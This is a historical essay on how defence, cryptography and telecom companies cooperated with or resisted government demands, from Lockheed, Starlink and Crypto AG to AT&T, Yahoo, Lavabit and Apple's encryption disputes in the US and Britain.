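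Lockheed was already weak after heavy losses on military programmes, and it could not deliver the TriStar without the engines. Britain would not keep paying to develop them unless Lockheed's finances were secure. In August 1971 Congress agreed to guarantee up to $250 million of bank loans to the company, by 192 votes to 189 in the House and 49 to 48 in the Senate. Lockheed could not pay dividends on its common stock while the guaranteed loans were outstanding. It repaid the loans in 1977, and the government profited from the fees it had charged.

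Britain bought its engine maker outright, while the United States guaranteed its aircraft maker's loans and left the company in private hands. A firm that may need its government's help to survive has one more reason to avoid a quarrel with it, though neither government was trying to make a company give up a policy in these cases.

In the 1980s the British government sold many state companies, including British Aerospace and, in 1987, Rolls-Royce. It wanted private money without foreign control, so it kept a golden share in each of these two companies. A golden share gives a government a veto over certain company decisions, whatever the size of its holding. Each share had a face value of £1 and was meant mainly to stop the company from removing the limits on foreign ownership in its articles of association.

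The veto did not cover what the companies built, and it hardly needed to, since the state was a major customer and licensed their exports. A government can also choose not to use such a share. In 1989 Britain waived the one it held in Jaguar so that Ford could buy the carmaker. (The US government adopted the device for US Steel in 2025.)

### Starlink near Crimea

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, looks like an exception to this history of compliance. Its Starlink satellites provide internet access through small portable terminals. SpaceX switched the service on in Ukraine days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and the Ukrainian army came to rely on it. That September, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones used Starlink for guidance and lost their connection before they arrived.

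Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), the first detailed account, said that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that there had been no coverage there, and that he had refused an emergency request to extend it to Sevastopol because SpaceX would then have been complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson corrected his account to say that Musk had declined to enable coverage in Crimea, where the Ukrainians had wrongly believed it was already active. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered engineers that month to cut service in other areas, including part of the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

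SpaceX refused Ukraine's request for service in Crimea, and the refusal stood. Musk said in September 2023 that US sanctions had prevented him from providing the service without Washington's approval, and that he would have turned it on if the President had ordered him to. No such order is known. The episode shows how much SpaceX could decide by itself in the middle of a war, but because the request came from a foreign government, it did not test whether the company could resist its own.

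SpaceX could refuse partly because it was selling a service that it ran itself. Once Lockheed has delivered a missile, the buyer decides where to fire it, but Starlink works only while SpaceX runs the network, and the company's software determines where a terminal can connect. Ukraine had no comparable network to switch to. Most of Starlink's customers were households and businesses, so the service did not depend on military orders. Musk also controlled the company's votes, so he did not need to persuade other shareholders. SpaceX as a whole still earned a great deal from NASA and the Pentagon, but they needed it too. In 2022 it was the only American company flying astronauts to the International Space Station.

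The Pentagon dealt with the problem by becoming a customer. In September 2022 SpaceX had asked it to take over the cost of Starlink in Ukraine, but Musk publicly withdrew the request after it leaked. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine under a contract with SpaceX, but would not disclose the terms. SpaceX was also developing Starshield, a version of Starlink for governments. Isaacson presents these arrangements as a way to let officials, rather than Musk, decide how the military used the satellites. Because the contract's terms were secret, it is unclear whether SpaceX kept a right to refuse particular operations.

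### Refusals on ethical grounds

It is hard to find a clear case of an established prime contractor refusing, on ethical grounds, to let its own government use its products for a particular purpose. This may be partly because people with strong objections to weapons seldom run weapons companies, and because a firm with doubts about a project can decline to bid.

The better-documented limits come from companies with large civilian markets. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that Starlink was never meant as a weapon and that the company had taken steps to restrict its use for controlling drones in Ukraine. DJI, a Chinese maker of mostly civilian drones, suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 and said it did not want its products used in combat. Neither company is known to have defied its own government in doing so.

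Textron, whose businesses include Bell helicopters, is a more ambiguous case. It stopped making cluster bombs in 2016 after years of criticism from campaigners, but it gave commercial reasons, saying that orders had fallen and that the political climate had made it difficult to get approval for foreign sales. Washington had already held up a transfer of the bombs to Saudi Arabia, so Textron was hardly resisting pressure to keep producing them.

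In 1974, workers at the Rolls-Royce plant in East Kilbride, Scotland, refused to service engines from the Chilean air force's Hawker Hunters, the type of jet that had bombed the presidential palace in the coup the year before. The British state owned Rolls-Royce by then. The engines sat in crates at the plant for four years, until lorries took them away one night in August 1978.

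## Cryptography companies and researchers, 1950 to 2013

The US government had pressed aircraft makers to build more, but it usually wanted cryptography companies to sell less or to sell weaker products. The NSA reads foreign governments' messages, and strong cipher machines on the open market made that harder. But the agency also has to protect American communications, so it sometimes wanted strong ciphers.

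### Crypto AG

The inventor Boris Hagelin made a fortune from a portable cipher machine that the US Army used in the Second World War. In the early 1950s he developed a better one, which briefly defeated American codebreakers. By then he had moved his company, Crypto AG, to Switzerland, where the US government could not license its exports. The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of a 2020 Washington Post investigation, describes how American officials responded.

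Over dinner in Washington in 1951, Hagelin made a secret agreement with William Friedman, an old friend and the leading American codebreaker. Hagelin would sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved, and everyone else would get older, weaker models. In return he would receive up to $700,000 in advance for lost sales. The Americans could also make a veiled threat to flood the market with surplus wartime machines. Hagelin kept his side of the bargain from the start, although American officials argued for years about theirs. In 1960 the CIA paid him $855,000 to renew the agreement, plus a $70,000 annual retainer.

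At first Hagelin only withheld good machines. Friedman thought asking him to rig the others would go too far. But Hagelin needed outside help to move from gears to electronics, and in 1967 Crypto AG released a model whose inner workings the NSA had designed. An NSA analyst had realized that a circuit could appear to produce endless random characters while repeating often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. The company sold secure versions to friendly governments and rigged ones to the rest.

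This arrangement still depended on one man, who was nearly 80, so the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, bought the company for about $5.75 million. Each held half the shares from 12 June 1970, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the new owners' identities, and only one board member knew of the CIA's role.

The company's engineers still noticed that its ciphers were weak. Executives let them believe that the designs came from Siemens, the German conglomerate that advised the firm. One engineer, Peter Frutiger, suspected that German intelligence was involved and apparently fixed Syria's machines without permission. The chief executive, Heinz Wagner, fired him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian traffic. The next year Wagner hired Mengia Caflisch, whom NSA officials considered "too bright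 to remain unwitting". She later designed an algorithm that the NSA worried it could not break. The factory had put it into 50 machines before executives found out, and the company sold those machines to banks to keep them away from foreign governments.

Wagner eventually told a few of the researchers that Crypto AG "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They took this to mean that the German government restricted the company's technology, and they seem to have pressed less hard afterwards. In 1979 the agencies recruited a Swedish mathematician, Kjell-Ove Widman, as the company's scientific adviser. He brought in the rigged designs, and his reputation discouraged employees from challenging them.

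At times in the 1980s, messages encrypted on Crypto AG's machines made up about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. That figure comes from the agencies' own histories, which present the operation as a triumph. In 1993, after Iran arrested a Crypto salesman and the arrest drew damaging publicity, the BND agreed to sell its half of the company to the CIA for $17 million. The CIA remained the owner until 2018. American officials gained complete control of a foreign supplier, but only by buying it and deceiving most of its staff.

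### IBM and the Data Encryption Standard

In 1971 Lloyds Bank asked IBM for a way to secure its cash dispensers. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, invited companies to propose a cipher for unclassified government data. It received nothing suitable and asked again in 1974, according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*. IBM then submitted the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES.

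According to the NSA's declassified history of the period, the agency disagreed internally about whether to help. A good public cipher could spread to foreign governments and drug traffickers. But the NSA had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting telephone calls by the US government and defence companies on a large scale. The agency chose to help and gave Walter Tuchman, who led IBM's team, a security clearance.

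The NSA also tried to limit how much the cipher would hamper its own work. It wanted IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, a factor of 256 from either proposal. Academic critics estimated that a machine costing about $9 million could break the cipher. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built one for under $250,000.

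Critics also suspected a hidden weakness, because IBM published the whole algorithm in the 1970s but would not explain its design. Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers, explained it in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. He revealed that by 1974 IBM's team knew about differential cryptanalysis, an attack that outsiders had not yet discovered.

The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a way he has chosen. DES mixes both messages with the same secret key, and the key's effect cancels out when he compares them. Lookup tables called S-boxes then scramble each message. A perfectly even table would turn a given input difference into every possible output difference equally often. In one DES table, however, a certain input difference produces one particular output difference in 8 of 32 pairs instead of 2. The attacker can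 work out the key by following the most likely differences through the cipher's 16 rounds and collecting enough pairs that fit.

IBM designed the tables so that no output difference would occur in more than 8 of the 32 pairs. Together with other precautions, this meant an attacker would need about 160 trillion chosen messages. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its design rules secret, because they would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers and gave the United States an advantage. Coppersmith had an interest in defending his own work, but the NSA's history also records that the agency helped strengthen the tables. Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that he told them about IBM's discovery shortly before their book went to press, after they had rediscovered the technique and published it themselves.

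After DES became a national standard in 1977, IBM faced years of suspicion, which it could have answered by publishing. No known order required its silence. The case resembles the NSA's reported request in 2026 that AI developers pause cryptography research, but IBM apparently shared the agency's concern, so the case is weak evidence of what a company could have refused.

### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

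University researchers were harder to keep quiet. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's published key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it, so strangers can communicate securely without exchanging a secret first. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT published a practical version, known as RSA. The NSA regarded the technique as secret because government cryptologists had found it years earlier. The agency had reviewed Rivest's grant application but had not recognized what he was working on. Its secrecy also made it hard for researchers to cooperate. According to Stanford Magazine, Hellman had tried to avoid the NSA's sensitive areas, but its staff would not tell him what they were.

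That July an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, giving only his home address. He warned that papers at its upcoming symposium might break arms export law. The organizers went ahead, and professors presented some of their students' papers so that the presenters would have their universities' support. The government took no action. A Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

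The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the government a stronger power, to forbid patent applicants to disclose their inventions. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), the Patent Office used it in 1978 against George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee who had invented an encryption device. Davida faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he revealed how the device worked to anyone except federal agents. The office did not give him a reason, an end date or any indication of how to appeal.

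Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021) quotes an agency account saying that Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, had decided to "err on the side of national security". After widely reported protests, the government rescinded Davida's order in June and the engineers' in October. The publicity evidently mattered a great deal, and an inventor who quietly obeyed such an order would have received none.

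Inman also considered asking Congress for a board that could restrict cryptographic information for up to five years, but the draft law went nowhere. He turned to negotiation. The American Council on Education, a universities' association, set up a group of nine that included the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review and in 1981 proposed a voluntary trial:

1. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal.
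2. It would return them promptly, explaining any changes or delays it wanted as far as it could.
3. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
4. Authors and publishers could ignore the result, or decline to take part at all.

Davida, the only member to vote against it, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers, in a field that published fewer than 100 a year. It raised security concerns about two, and the parties settled both. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found the scheme still running, with few requests for changes and no apparent lasting harm to research.

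The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might be published, since journals considered manuscripts at the same time as the agency. Wallerstein doubted that the model would transfer easily to other fields, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and the agency reviewing their papers understood the subject well.

Research grants gave the government another way to review cryptography research before publication. In 1980 the NSA told the National Science Foundation that publishing the results of work proposed by Adleman and Rivest would damage national security, and offered to discuss funding the work itself. The foundation funded Adleman anyway, but required him to submit potentially classifiable results and wait up to 60 days for a decision. MIT objected to this condition and negotiated different wording for Rivest's grant. MIT was already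 sending its cryptography papers to the NSA at the same time as to other experts.

Inman eventually changed his mind about the threat. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) quotes him telling Stanford Magazine that he would have been interested in how quickly the researchers could make their systems available.

### Export limits and the Clipper chip

A company that wanted to sell encryption abroad needed a licence. In the early 1990s the State Department treated most products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, and the NSA advised it on applications. *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992) records that the NSA told a Houston Chronicle reporter it approved over 90% of the cryptographic products the department referred to it. That figure leaves out companies that never applied, and it includes any products that makers weakened to get approval.

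Lotus, which IBM owned by 1996, found a way to sell longer keys abroad. Its Notes software used 64-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys elsewhere, and foreign customers were losing confidence in the 40-bit version. Lotus gave them 64-bit keys too, but the software encrypted 24 of the bits with a public key belonging to the US government and attached the result to the message. The government could decrypt those 24 bits and had to search for only the other 40.

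A 64-bit key has 2^64 possible values, or about 18 quintillion. With 24 bits known to the US government, it had only 2^40 left to try, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer testing a billion keys a second would need about 585 years to try all the 64-bit keys, but only 18 minutes to try the remaining 2^40. Foreign customers gained much better protection against everyone except the US government. Ray Ozzie, who developed Notes, said that "we were desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution", according to IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996).

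Export rules could not stop Americans from using strong encryption within the United States. In 1992 AT&T introduced a device that encrypted ordinary telephone calls with DES, and officials feared that it would defeat wiretaps. The NSA had developed an alternative, the Clipper chip. Blaze, a cryptographer who studied the chip, explains its principle, called key escrow, in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. At the start of every encrypted call, a phone with the chip sent a copy of that call's key, encrypted with another key that the government knew. Officials with legal authority for a wiretap could recover the call's key and listen, however strong the cipher was.

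The government persuaded AT&T to switch its devices from DES to Clipper by offering to buy them. A federal memo from February 1993, published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC 1993), describes a plan to buy 9,000 devices at about $1,000 each, or about $9 million in total. AT&T recalled its DES units when the White House announced Clipper that April, according to Crypto Museum.

The government could not make other customers want the new version. Almost every written comment on the proposed standard opposed it, but the government adopted it for voluntary use in February 1994. That year Matt Blaze, then at AT&T, published a flaw that let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. Blaze recalls in a note to his photographs, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, that the government was the only major customer and left most of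 its units unopened for over ten years. AT&T later sold the division that made them.

### Why the controls gave way

Export limits also failed to keep strong encryption away from foreigners. DES was public, and programmers abroad could implement it without American help. The NSA's history cites a 1994 study that counted some 1,952 products developed and distributed in 33 countries. In Ding and Dafoe's formula, publication had sharply reduced the "nationalization" of cryptography, because rivals could get it whether or not an American firm sold it to them. The controls still cost American companies sales. RSA, which the MIT inventors had started, set up an Australian division that could export freely, according to a Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News.

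Commercial demand also gave the companies allies. Banks had invested in DES, online shops needed to protect card numbers, and American software makers wanted to sell the same product everywhere. By 1999 more than half the members of the House had sponsored a bill to loosen the controls. Because most encryption companies earned their living from private customers, they could also risk annoying the NSA, a freedom aircraft makers had rarely had.

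Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. He argued that code was speech, and a federal judge agreed. While the case was under way, President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department, whose export rules the government later applied to AI models. The suit continued, and in May 1999 an appeals panel ruled 2 to 1 that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on publishing source code.

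That September, the White House announced that it would relax the rules. From January 2000, companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a single government review, and people could post public source code online if they notified the government. Bernstein's contribution to the change is unclear. The appeals court had agreed to rehear his case, which cancelled the panel's ruling, and the suit ended in 2003 without a final decision on the constitutional question. The legal risk probably strengthened the industry's long-standing argument for relaxing the rules. Lotus no longer needed its compromise and offered strong encryption worldwide from Notes release 5.0.4, according to a company document reposted as *US export regulation changes*.

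### RSA Security

RSA had led the public campaign against Clipper, with posters of a sinking ship captioned "Sink Clipper!" Under its chief executive, Jim Bidzos, it also fought the export rules. Bidzos stepped down in 1999, and many of the leading engineers left when the company moved its research laboratory from California to Massachusetts. By 2005 BSafe, its encryption toolkit for software developers, and related tools brought in only $27.5 million of the company's $310 million revenue. Victor Chan, who led engineering until 2005, told Reuters that when he joined, "there were 10 people in the labs, and we were fighting the NSA".

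Encryption software makes its keys from random numbers, and anyone who can predict the numbers can reconstruct the keys. RSA chose Dual Elliptic Curve, a random number generator developed inside the NSA, as the default in BSafe. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had picked the generator's fixed values could have kept a secret number that made its output predictable. In September 2013 the New York Times, citing documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that the agency had deliberately created such a back door.

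That December, *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, 2013, Reuters) reported, citing two sources familiar with the contract, that RSA had received $10 million under a deal that made the generator BSafe's default. Former employees said that business managers had handled the deal without the technical staff who might have objected. Several also said that officials had presented the generator as an advance and hidden their ability to break it. RSA adopted it before the government's standards agency approved it, and the NSA then cited its early use inside the government to argue for approval.

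RSA "categorically" denied entering a secret contract to use a generator it knew to be flawed. It said it had chosen Dual Elliptic Curve in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in improving encryption, and had never made a contract intending to weaken its products. It did not deny receiving the $10 million. Reuters described the payment as more than a third of the division's revenue in the previous year. The payment equals 36% of the division's 2005 revenue, which would put the contract in 2006. If both dates are right, RSA may have chosen the generator before it agreed to be paid for keeping it as the default.

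It is plausible that RSA didn't know about the problem when it signed, as Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, concluded in its analysis of the company's denial. RSA's conduct after the 2007 warning is harder to explain. The company said it had relied on the standards agency to judge the matter, but the agency had approved several generators without recommending any of them as a default. RSA kept the NSA's generator as BSafe's default for six more years, until September 2013, when the standards agency advised against using it.

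## Telephone, internet and device companies after 2001

Telephone companies lost the choice of whether to build networks that officials could wiretap before the attacks of September 2001, when the U.S. Congress's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994) required them to do so. The FBI had worried that digital exchanges would make wiretaps slow or impossible. Under the Act, a carrier must be able to isolate one customer's calls and pass them to the government as they happen, once a court order or "other lawful authorization" allows it.

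The carriers won some concessions. Congress authorized $500 million to help pay for the changes, and equipment installed by the start of 1995 counted as compliant until the government paid to modify it or the carrier replaced or substantially upgraded it. Officials may not require or forbid any particular design. A carrier need not decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and holds the key, and the Act exempts "information services" such as email. It also requires a carrier employee to help activate any wiretap inside an exchange. Carriers had to be able to carry out wiretaps, but they could still refuse to do so without lawful authority.

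The Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon later targeted the wiretap systems, according to eSecurity Planet's *FCC Drops Telecom Cyber Rules Despite China Espionage Warnings*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in January 2025 that the Act required carriers to secure their networks, but withdrew the ruling that November, saying it had misread the law (FCC, 2025).

### AT&T and Qwest

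In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to collect some communications without warrants from the court that oversees intelligence wiretaps. The agency's inspector general described how companies took part in a draft report that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. Three companies gave the NSA access to about 81% of international calls into and out of the United States. The draft identifies them only by letter, but in 2015 the New York Times and ProPublica used other leaked documents to show that AT&T was the agency's most important partner. AT&T was praised in one document for its "extreme willingness to help".

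Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, had already described part of the system in 2006. In a San Francisco exchange, AT&T had installed splitters that divided the light in its fibre-optic cables and sent a complete copy of the traffic to a locked room that only people with NSA clearance could enter.

The government gave the companies letters to reassure them. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2007 that all the letters said the President had authorized the surveillance, and all but one said the Attorney General had found it lawful. The exception, which covered less than 60 days, said the President's counsel had found it lawful. The telegraph companies in SHAMROCK had relied on similar assurances, mostly spoken.

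Qwest, a telephone company based in Denver, refused to give the government its customers' call records. A lawyer for its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said the government had asked for them in 2001 without a warrant or court approval. According to CBS News, he said Qwest had decided the request broke privacy law, while AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth complied. BellSouth denied this, and USA Today, which had first reported BellSouth's involvement, later said it could not confirm that involvement. The newspaper also reported that the NSA had hinted to Qwest that it might lose out on classified work if it kept refusing.

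Nacchio also alleged, in court papers unsealed in October 2007, that the NSA had approached Qwest more than six months before the attacks and that the government withdrew a $200 million contract after the company refused (Nakashima and Eggen, *Wiretap request sought pre-9/11*). Details of the programme were redacted from the papers, so this may have been a different request from the one for call records.

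There are good reasons to doubt the allegation. Nacchio was appealing his conviction on 19 counts of insider trading for selling $52 million of Qwest stock in 2001. He argued that he had honestly expected lucrative government contracts when he made optimistic forecasts, according to ABA Journal's *US Had Spy Program Before Sept. 11, Ex-CEO Says*. He said in his own filing that he left the February 2001 meeting with the NSA optimistic about revenue from the agency, according to ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO*, although the trial court barred testimony about what else happened there. A prosecution document quoted by emptywheel (2007) listed Qwest among more than a dozen "strategic vendors" to the group that won the big NSA computing contract in July 2001.

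Henson (2007), in *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations*, reported that such documents refuted the allegation. That is too strong, because a vendor's share could be much smaller than the work Nacchio had hoped for. James Payne, who handled Qwest's relations with the government, told prosecutors that NSA officials often brought up the secret programme and "expressed disappointment" at the refusal. According to Washington Merry-Go-Round (2013), he described a feeling that a frustrated NSA might turn other agencies against the company too. But the judge thought the link between the refusal and the lost contract was too weak to put before the jury. The evidence that Qwest refused is fairly strong, but nobody has shown that the government punished it for refusing.

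### The immunity law of 2008

After the New York Times revealed the warrantless surveillance programme in December 2005, customers filed about 40 lawsuits against telephone companies. In July 2006 a federal judge refused to dismiss the leading case against AT&T. He wrote that no reasonable company in AT&T's position could have believed the alleged mass surveillance was legal.

Congress ended the cases with the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008. The Act required courts to dismiss a suit if the Attorney General certified that the company had been assured in writing that the surveillance was lawful and authorized by the President. The Attorney General could also certify that a company had not helped, so a dismissal did not reveal which companies had. Judges could check that substantial evidence supported the certification, but the company did not have to show that the surveillance had been legal.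 The judge dismissed the cases in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to revive them in 2012.

A hypothetical telephone company with 10 million customers receives a government request for customer data that may be illegal. Federal law on stored communications gives each successful plaintiff at least $1,000, so losing a lawsuit brought on behalf of all its customers could cost the company $10 billion. If its lawyers put the chance of that at 10%, the expected cost of complying is $1 billion. If they also think there is an 80% chance that Congress would shield the company from liability, the expected cost falls to $200 million, while the cost of refusing, such as lost government contracts, stays the same.

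Immunity therefore makes the next company more likely to comply, and it does nothing for a company that refused the same request. It also encourages executives to ask for a reassuring letter rather than investigate whether the programme is lawful. Supporters of the law replied that the companies had acted in good faith during an emergency and could not check classified legal opinions. They feared that without protection, companies would hesitate over lawful requests too. Congress could have partly addressed that concern by having the government pay any damages, which would have let the courts rule on the programme.

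### Yahoo's secret challenge

A law Congress passed in August 2007 let the government order companies, rather than just ask them, to help it monitor people it reasonably believed to be abroad, without a separate warrant for each person. Yahoo refused the orders it received that November and became the first company known to challenge such orders.

Yahoo argued that the orders violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches, which Americans keep when they travel abroad. It objected that no judge would review the surveillance of a particular person in advance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ruled against Yahoo in April 2008, relying partly on classified government procedures that the company was not allowed to see.

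Yahoo appealed and asked to wait for the result before complying. The court refused, and the government asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. Yahoo would have owed about $26 million after four weeks and about $7.2 billion after twelve, more than its revenue for 2007. It began to comply in May.

In August the appeals court let Yahoo argue on its users' behalf but rejected its argument. The court held that surveillance of foreign powers and their agents for national security did not need a warrant, and that the government's safeguards made the searches reasonable. It published a redacted opinion in January 2009 without Yahoo's name, so Yahoo's users had no way of knowing that the company had fought for them. Yahoo won permission to identify itself only after Snowden's leaks in 2013, and about 1,500 pages of the record became public in September 2014. The Washington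 Post reported that officials had used the ruling to persuade other technology companies that the demands were constitutional.

### Lavabit closes

Ladar Levison ran Lavabit, an encrypted email service in Texas with about 400,000 accounts. In June 2013 investigators obtained an order to record who was communicating with one user, who turned out to be Snowden. Levison had obeyed earlier court orders about individual accounts. This time the FBI also wanted the private keys that protected the connections between Lavabit and all its users, because it could not read one account's traffic without them.

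Levison offered to write a program for $3,500 that would collect only the target's data. The government did not want to depend on him to collect the evidence, and the court ordered him to hand over the keys. He delivered them as 11 pages of tiny print, which would have been laborious to type into a computer. The judge then fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied them in usable form. Levison gave in after two days and shut the service down on 8 August.

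Levison had complied with the order to hand over Lavabit's encryption keys, but by closing the company he made sure the government could not use them to watch its users from then on. A gag order barred him from telling users why he had closed it. In 2014 an appeals court upheld the contempt finding without deciding whether the government could demand such keys, because Levison had not properly raised his main arguments in the lower court. He had appeared at an early hearing without a lawyer. Few larger companies could do the same, since closing would put thousands of employees out of work and lose most of the owners' money.

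### Apple and the locked iPhone

In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used for work. Apple gave investigators the data it held, including an online backup from October. But the phone was locked, and Apple had designed it so that even Apple could not read its contents without the passcode.

On 16 February 2016, a judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would stop the phone from erasing itself after ten wrong passcodes, remove the delays between guesses and let investigators enter the guesses by computer. Each guess took about 80 milliseconds, so a computer could try every four-digit code in about 13 minutes and every six-digit code in about 22 hours.

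The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used it to make a telephone company help install a device that recorded dialled numbers. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how heavy the burden was and whether the police needed its help. Prosecutors argued that Apple met the same test because it had written the phone's software and only software with Apple's digital signature would run on it.

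Apple replied that the telephone company had used such devices in its own business, while the software the FBI wanted did not exist. Apple estimated that creating it would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks. It also argued that Congress had declined to give the government this power in the 1994 wiretap law, which bars officials from dictating a product's design. Apple cited the Bernstein litigation, in which courts had treated code as speech, and said that forcing its engineers to write and sign software would be compelled speech. Prosecutors called the software a functional tool for one phone and accused Apple of protecting its marketing.

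In a separate drug case on 29 February, a judge in Brooklyn refused to order Apple to unlock a phone. He thought the government was asking courts for a power that Congress had chosen not to grant. His ruling did not bind the California court, and no appeals court resolved the disagreement. The day before the California hearing in March, prosecutors said an outside party had shown them another way into the phone in that case, and a week later they dropped the case.

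Apple had avoided writing the software but had not established a right to refuse. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2018 that the FBI had gone to court before asking all its own specialists for help. One unit knew a contractor who was nearly ready to unlock the phone, and an official in another unit was frustrated when the contractor's solution ended the court case. Some officials apparently wanted a legal precedent as well as the data.

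### Apple and the British notice

British law gives the government a clearer power. It can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to help with surveillance and can require it to remove encryption it has applied. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, explain that the notice does not itself authorize surveillance, which still needs a warrant. The company must keep the notice secret unless a minister allows disclosure.

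The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Britain had given Apple such a notice covering Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for its iCloud storage service. Apple normally keeps the keys to customers' iCloud backups, so it can decrypt the backups in response to a warrant. With the setting on, most of the keys exist only on the customer's devices. The notice reportedly required Apple to be able to provide access to such data worldwide.

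Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and brought a legal challenge. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* describes Apple as withdrawing the feature rather than complying, while Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, suggests that Apple effectively complied by withdrawing it. The distinction makes little difference to British customers who could no longer turn the setting on, because Apple kept the keys to their backups. But Apple did not give the government the access it reportedly wanted to protected data in the rest of the world.

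The US government took Apple's side. In July 2025 the Financial Times quoted a British official who said the American vice president was "very annoyed" and the Home Office would have to back down. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. Britain reportedly issued a second order in September. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as limited to British users. British officials told the Financial Times that the US government was no longer pressing them to withdraw the order.

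The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears surveillance cases, dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second one in July 2026. In their judgment of 19 November, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) confirmed that Apple had received a notice. The British government had argued that even confirming this would damage national security. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes that the government claimed it had investigated the leaks and found no source, but gave no details. The judges inferred that the government had authorized the briefings to journalists.

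They have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and its contents remain secret. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), Apple disputes whether ministers can use the law to regulate the security features a company offers, and whether the notice interferes too much with privacy. The parties hope for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. As of late November, new users in Britain still could not turn the setting on. Existing users could keep it for now, but Apple has said they will eventually have to turn it off.

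### What separated the outcomes

| Company | What the government wanted | Did it already exist? | Public during the dispute? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Customers' communications | Yes | Not until 2005 | Cooperated and received immunity |
| Qwest | Customers' call records | Yes | No | Refused |
| Yahoo | Users' messages | Yes | No | Lost, then complied |
| Lavabit | Encryption keys | Yes | Only after closure | Surrendered the keys and closed |
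| Apple in the US | New software | No | Yes | Government dropped the case |
| Apple in the UK | Access to encrypted backups | No | Yes, through leaks | Withdrew the feature in Britain; case pending |

Dependence on government revenue mattered most when officials were asking for voluntary help. Even then it does not explain everything, because AT&T and Qwest both wanted government business, yet AT&T agreed to help and Qwest refused. Once the government had a court order, having other customers gave a company little protection. Yahoo and Lavabit both lost in court, although they earned almost nothing from the state.

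Publicity probably helped Apple in 2016, even though 51% of Americans in a Pew poll that February said it should unlock the phone and 38% said it should not. Because the case was public, Google, Microsoft and many others could file arguments supporting Apple, which nobody could do for Yahoo. Apple had asked the government to file its request under seal, according to the New York Times, but prosecutors made it public. In the British dispute, leaks brought Apple a far more powerful ally, the US government. Apple later received permission to brief the US Attorney General and Vice President but not Congress, according to a letter from two American legislators quoted by Carmichael and colleagues.

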